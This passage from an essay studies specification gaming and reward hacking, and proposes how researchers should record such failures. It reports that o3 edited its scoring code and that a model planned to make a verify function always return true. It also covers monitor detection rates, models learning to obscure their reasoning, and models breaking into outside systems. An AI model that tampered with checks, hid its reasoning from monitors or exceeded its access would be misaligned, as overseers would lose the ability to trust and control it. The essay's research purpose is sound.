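OpenAI discovered its models' growing use of the word "goblin" without a benchmark. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

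With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a bigger rise, and a second analysis found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Compared with the rest of ChatGPT, the number of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers the model gave to the same task during training, with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with those words.

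This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread through a loop in which the reward made creatures more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for further training, and the model learned to use the words more widely. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

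OpenAI also found that mentions grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. That fits the explanation, but it would also fit some other cause that affected all the answers. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a drop in goblin mentions will not show how much each change contributed.

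The goblins are a mild case of specification gaming. Mentioning the creatures raised the measured score (R) but added little to the style OpenAI wanted (U), and the repetition became annoying. OpenAI contrasts them with faults that show up as a sudden change in a test result or training measurement. People noticed the goblins by reading the models' output, and noticed them the same way in GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone knew the cause.

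### Reading what the models wrote

In the early cases, researchers had to work out what a system was exploiting from its behaviour alone. Murphy could only suggest why his program paused Tetris. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they act. When the engineer repeated METR's test, fragments of o3's reasoning included "There's a hack" and a remark that real training was unnecessary for the score.

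Such statements are common but not universal. MIRI cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The statements are most likely to be informative when the exploit is complicated. METR gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and supplied the clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect that it had done so.

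METR also concludes that the models know users don't want this cheating and do it anyway. That claim about what models understand is harder to support than a claim that they game their tasks. A researcher who only wants to find the exploit can use the written reasoning as a lead and check it against the code.

Modern tests produce too much text for people to read in full. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, built to test how well AI monitors detect reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. To find natural cases of hacking, METR looked for odd scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had models classify transcripts. People then reviewed each case. METR found 103 examples this way of hacking that no prompt had asked for.

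METR probably missed other cases. The collection includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed harmless without reviewing them, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, to be wrong. Not all of the mislabelled transcripts would contain hacking, because METR's labels also cover other behaviour, such as giving up early. But 490 is large compared with the 103 known cases, and METR warns that its counts don't show how often hacking occurs.

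OpenAI predicted in the o3 system card that reliable detection of reward hacking would probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning. In METR's tests, giving monitors the written reasoning made little difference for detecting hacking, although it was very important for detecting deliberate underperformance. METR suspects that it made little difference for hacking because a hack has to appear in the model's output, usually its code.

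How METR found its examples may have strengthened this result. A hack that produced neither an unusual score nor telltale words was less likely to enter the collection, so the monitors were tested on few subtle cases.

At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs. For METR's tests of GPT-5, *EvilGenie* gives a false positive rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. If those rates applied to all 789 attempts, the monitor would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 honest attempts. A person would then have to read about 50 transcripts instead of 789, but would miss three hacks.

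Cheating is harder to detect in long transcripts. While developing a way to audit 1,518 test runs for *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) noticed that their AI judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious patterns and a human reviewer who settled the remaining disagreements. They found far more cheating than earlier audits of the same benchmark had, partly because they looked for more kinds of it and counted failed attempts.

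Developers could also lose a model's written reasoning as evidence. MIRI warns that if training penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model can learn to obscure that reasoning and keep hacking.

Some failures still go unnoticed until something breaks. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during testing, and MIRI reports that the company noticed more than two months of related activity inside its own systems only after a system crash. Anthropic's models also entered real outside systems during security tests that year, which the company attributed partly to a misconfigured test environment.

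### Control of the reward channel

Krakovna wrote that she knew of no agent that had gained control of its reward channel. She distinguished this from exploiting a scoring bug, of which her list had many examples. The Q\*bert agent, for instance, triggered an error that gave it points, but it had no way to edit the game.

In METR's tests, o3 edited the code that produced its score. The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files was arguably an earlier exception to Krakovna's remark, but that deletion came from a random mutation that happened to improve the candidate's score. The o3 model could read the scoring code, and it changed the part that would give it a better result.

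METR's score only measured the model, whereas a reward used in training also changes it, so a model that controlled its reward could reinforce its own behaviour. MIRI quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models produced during training, including a plan to "circumvent verify to always return true", which would make the checking function approve any answer. The quotation is good evidence that a model planned to tamper with a check during training, but it does not show whether the plan worked. Neither case shows a model keeping control of its reward beyond a single task.

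## What should be recorded when an experiment fails in a surprising way?

A model's plan to make a checking function approve every answer would be better evidence with a note of what happened next. Many older stories have similar gaps. Krakovna's list of examples has columns for the behaviour and its source, but none for how many runs showed it, what the researchers first suspected, which version of the code they used or whether their repair worked. A record with eight fields would cover these points:

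1. the objective as written, meaning the scoring rule or code itself
2. the outcome the designers intended
3. how somebody noticed the behaviour
4. the first explanation anyone gave
5. the test that settled the cause
6. the number of runs that showed the behaviour, out of the total
7. the code version, with a video or transcript
8. the repair, and what happened when the experiment ran again

### A case for each field

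A saved copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes a simulated creature whose task was to stick to a ceiling. Its score was its average height during the run, and it used a physics bug to snap out of bounds. Having the scoring rule written down makes this behavior much easier to understand. Average height doesn't depend on touching the ceiling, so a creature thrown far above it would beat one that clung on.

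The intended outcome needs its own field because a score is often consistent with several intentions. Another entry describes a robot that earned reward for staying on a track. At a curve, it reversed along the straight section behind it by alternating left and right turns. It stayed on the track, so the case counts as gaming only because the designer wanted the robot to follow the path forward. Researchers should fill in this field before the run, since knowing the result can change what they remember wanting.

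Researchers should record how they noticed the behaviour, so that others know where to look. In one experiment, people judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A video from the same camera would mislead readers too, so researchers should also record which view showed that the hand wasn't holding the object.

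Accounts of gaming rarely record what people first thought was happening, and doctors' reports leave out their first explanations too. *Osteomyelitis of the jaws in patients with pycnodysostosis*, a review of reports on bone infection in people with a rare skeletal disease, checked 20 articles against a standard reporting checklist. All 20 described the clinical findings, but only one mentioned other diagnoses the doctors had considered.

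When a behaviour has two plausible explanations, the record should include the test that settled the cause. An agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge learned to make a key reappear. Krakovna's list gives the cause as a flaw in the emulator but adds that the game's makers may have intended it. Someone could test this by repeating the same moves on an original console. If the key reappeared there, the emulator would not be at fault.

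Researchers who report how many runs produced an exploit need to specify whether a run is a training run or a test game. In the Q\*bert experiment, one of the three main training runs found the high-scoring exploit, but the finished network made it work in at most eight of 30 test games, so either fraction could be reported as the rate.

For evolved systems, it helps to save the ancestors as well as the final version. Lehman and colleagues describe a swimming creature from Krcah's system with a small fin on its back that seemed to have no use. Its history showed that the fin had begun as a large block, which evolution shrank and moved out of the way because mutations could not remove a body part. For commercial AI systems, the record needs a version number. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn that a product can change substantially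 while keeping its name.

The repair field should list each change and its effect. Cheney's team made three changes at once to stop their soft robots from vibrating across the ground, so their account doesn't show which change was necessary.

### The record for Feldt's aircraft brake

Feldt's 1997 experiment is one of the better-documented early cases, but the anecdote in Lehman's collection leaves several fields empty.

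| Field | What the anecdote gives | What might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Objective as written | A perfect score for very low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, but no formula | The original code or paper |
| Intended outcome | Stop aircraft quickly but safely | No gap |
| How somebody noticed | Nearly perfect solutions almost at once | No gap |
| First explanation | No bug found in the algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator | Notes from 1997, if any exist |
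| Test that settled the cause | The cause, an overflow in the force calculation, but not the test | Notes, or a rerun of the old code |
| Runs showing it, out of the total | Neither number | Logs, if any survive |
| Code version and video or transcript | Neither | Saved files |
| Repair and result | Neither | The later code or paper |

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, distinguish facts that an editor merely lacks from facts that nobody can recover, for example because the logs are gone. An outsider can't tell which kind most of the gaps in Feldt's record are. The order of the early suspicions is most likely to be lost, because it may exist only in memory. If no logs survive, nobody can find out whether the overflow also occurred in runs that no one looked at.

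Paeth and colleagues describe a partial remedy in one of the classification schemes used with the AI Incident Database. The scheme labels each technical fact as known or potential, and keeps the passage and reasoning behind the label. A record of specification gaming could similarly mark each field as measured, inferred or remembered.

### How many runs must somebody inspect?

A researcher who looks at a few runs can easily miss a rare behaviour. If it occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that none of n inspected runs shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

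1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour present in 0.7% of runs, this gives about 13% for 20 runs and 50% for 100.

Seeing nothing still limits how common the behaviour can be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. Because e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n. For small samples, 3/n is slightly too high, giving 15% for 20 runs where the exact bound is 14%.

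| Runs inspected | Chance of seeing a 0.7% behaviour | Upper bound if none shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 14% |
| 100 | 50% | 3% |
| 427 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

These figures hold only if the inspector recognises the behaviour every time. If the inspector recognises it only half the time, the effective rate falls from 0.7% to 0.35%, and the chance of catching it in 100 runs falls from 50% to about 30%. The upper bound doubles to 6%.

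Inspecting the highest-scoring runs is a better way to find gaming than picking runs at random, but a bad way to measure how often it happens. Suppose 7 of 1,000 runs game the score and all seven are among the top 50. Someone who inspects those 50 will find every case, but would overstate the rate by reporting 7 in 50 instead of 7 in 1,000. The record should therefore give the number of runs, the number inspected and how the researchers chose which to inspect.

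Creatures from one evolving population share ancestors, so a thousand that use the same exploit may all have inherited it from one ancestor and can't be counted as independent cases. To estimate how often evolution finds an exploit, a researcher has to restart the search many times and count each restart as one run.

### How doctors report single cases

Doctors have long published reports on one or a few patients. In *The clinical case report*, Nissen and Wynn (2014) think such reports are most valuable for detecting new things. The reports also take little time and money to produce, because the doctor has usually done most of the work while treating the patient.

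The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe abnormalities in babies whose mothers had taken it. A letter in *The Lancet* warned of the danger on 16 December 1961, and further case reports followed. But Nissen and Wynn point out that the manufacturer had announced two weeks earlier that it would withdraw the drug, so the letter can't have prompted that decision, though it could still alert doctors elsewhere.

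Case reports describe an outcome without giving the number of attempts behind it. *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* gives the example of a 2003 report on a patient whose stubborn hiccups stopped after the Heimlich manoeuvre, the abdominal thrust used for choking. The report didn't include the number of other patients with hiccups the doctors had treated this way, so readers couldn't tell whether it had worked once in one attempt or once in fifty.

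Selective reporting also biases collections of cases. Nissen and Wynn cite a study which found that only 5% of the case reports in *The Lancet* described a treatment that failed. Collections of specification gaming examples have the opposite bias, towards failures.

Medical journals have tried to improve case reports with a checklist. *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports* (Rison, Kidd and Koch, 2013) describes its 13 items, which 27 people with experience writing and editing case reports helped develop. Several items, including the timeline, the diagnostic assessment and the outcome, correspond to fields in the proposed record. The checklist can make a report more complete, but it can't supply the denominator if the doctor didn't know it.

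Doctors rely on later research to weed out false alarms, but often nobody does it. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, describe their earlier study of 63 published case reports of suspected drug reactions. Almost six years after the reports were published, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies had supported only three. A reader can't tell whether the rest are true.

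Drug-safety researchers also try to work around the missing denominator by comparing the share of reports about one drug that mention a reaction with the share for other drugs. For example, if 30 of 1,000 reports on one drug mentioned a rash and 100 of 10,000 reports on other drugs did, the shares would be 3% and 1%. That difference would be a reason to investigate, but news coverage of the drug could have caused it, and it wouldn't show how many users get a rash. Loke and colleagues found 56 suspected new reactions identified this way, but no study that confirmed any of them. Someone who compared types of exploit in Krakovna's list would have the same difficulty.

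### How aviation reports accidents and near misses

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) uses aviation as a model for the AI Incident Database. Aviation authorities distinguish an accident, which involves loss of life or substantial damage, from an incident, which makes an accident much more likely. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them.

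Expert investigators examine the cases before their reports go into the shared database, which helps keep out false explanations. Airlines also know how far they fly and how many passengers they carry, so accident rates can be calculated reliably. McGregor writes that fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and partly credits the database. The figure doesn't show how much the database contributed, since aircraft and training improved over the same period.

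The United States also has a confidential channel for near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. This gives people a reason to admit mistakes that no investigator would otherwise hear about. But NASA doesn't verify most reports, and because reporting is voluntary, a rise in the number of reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

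### The AI Incident Database

McGregor argued that the database was needed because the AI industry had no shared record of its failures, so companies repeated mistakes. A product manager planning a video service for children, for instance, could look up an earlier case in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos. McGregor also borrowed an idea from computer security, where a public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a unique number so that everyone can identify it in the same way.

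The database handles disputed facts by attaching several reports to one incident. Its entry on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes began with 18 reports. Editors don't rule on who is right. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, which took effect on 1 October 2026, they should record public allegations of harm in cautious language and rewrite or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. This makes the uncertainty clear, but a false report can stay in the database until somebody disproves it.

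The database counts incidents but has no good way to account for how much the systems were used. In 2020 McGregor hoped it would help researchers track how the rate of incidents changes over time in fields such as policing, where a search then found 14. The 2026 guide warns against treating incident counts as safety rates unless the researcher also knows how much people used the systems. The 14 policing incidents, for example, could reflect a few careless police forces or very wide use of a fairly safe tool.

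### Must anyone report a harmless laboratory result?

The reporting duties that Paeth and colleagues described in 2024 would not cover most of the cases in the collections. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents, which it defines by harm, to national authorities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also defines AI incidents by harm. Colorado passed a law that year requiring reports of algorithmic discrimination. None of these would cover Feldt's brake, which endangered only simulated pilots.

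Some definitions are broader. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, which are events that could have caused real harm but did not. Even this definition would exclude OpenAI's boat, which could not have harmed anyone. The paper notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. By that standard, a GenProg candidate that deletes files inside its virtual machine is probably not a near miss, because the safeguard worked. GenProg's email-sending programs are closer to qualifying, since they affected a service outside the experiment.

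Under the 2026 guide, the default is to leave out benchmark failures that stay inside testing. The AI Incident Database contains OpenAI's boat, but editors would probably not accept it as an incident if it were first submitted today. They might accept it as an "issue", the database's term for a possible harm that has not yet occurred. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, report that a backlog of such submissions had built up within two years of the database's launch. The submission form covers when an event happened and who was harmed, but not how many runs took place. A good record of a harmless result therefore depends on researchers choosing to keep one.

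### Objections to keeping such records

Once a researcher has found the cause, most of the record takes little time to write, but counting how often the behaviour occurred can take much longer. Inspecting 427 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 36 hours, which many teams could not justify for a curiosity. But "seen once in 20 inspected runs" takes a moment to write and is far more useful than "seen once". Researchers can leave the larger count for behaviours that might affect their conclusions.

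If researchers had to record everything, the important cases would be hard to find. Loke and colleagues describe this problem in drug safety, where systems that accept every suspicion detect more real reactions but also collect many irrelevant or incomplete reports. Few of the everyday laboratory problems that Woo and Walsh observed would warrant a full eight-field record. A reasonable threshold is to write one when a behaviour scored well but failed the intended task, or when it would have changed a published result. A line in the laboratory log is enough for the rest.

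Repeated cases can share a record. The AI Incident Database groups events as "variants" if they involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. Its original design included a public leaderboard that ranked contributors by the number of reports they submitted. McGregor wanted to encourage volunteers, but the number of reports is itself a proxy, and someone could climb the rankings by submitting trivial ones.

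Companies have stronger reasons not to record or share failures. McGregor argues that once people have listed and shared bad outcomes, a company can no longer proceed in ignorance of them. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer to write nothing down, because a record could later show that the company knew about a fault. A transcript might also reveal trade secrets or a benchmark's answers.

Confidential reporting would reduce the legal risk, but removing names offers little protection when only a few companies train the most advanced models. Hiding the source also makes a report harder to check, and the tank legend spread for decades partly because nobody could check it. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the code and transcripts, check them and publish the other fields. Experience in medicine gives some reassurance that such rules need not stop people from reporting. In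 1995 the psychiatrist Isaac Marks feared that requiring patients' written consent would discourage case reports, but Nissen and Wynn conclude from the large number still published that it did not. The reassurance is limited because patients' privacy is a different concern from a company's legal liability.

It is hard to resist favouring entertaining cases, because they attract readers. Nissen and Wynn list entertainment as a merit of case reports, though a weak one. They also warn that vivid cases tempt people to generalise and that rare ones distract from common problems. Rison and colleagues quote the physician William Osler's advice to "always note and record the unusual". To estimate how often gaming occurs, researchers must also record ordinary runs. A team that inspected 300 randomly chosen runs and found no gaming could publish a dull but useful report giving the objective, the method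 of inspection, the number of runs and an upper bound of 1% on the rate of gaming.
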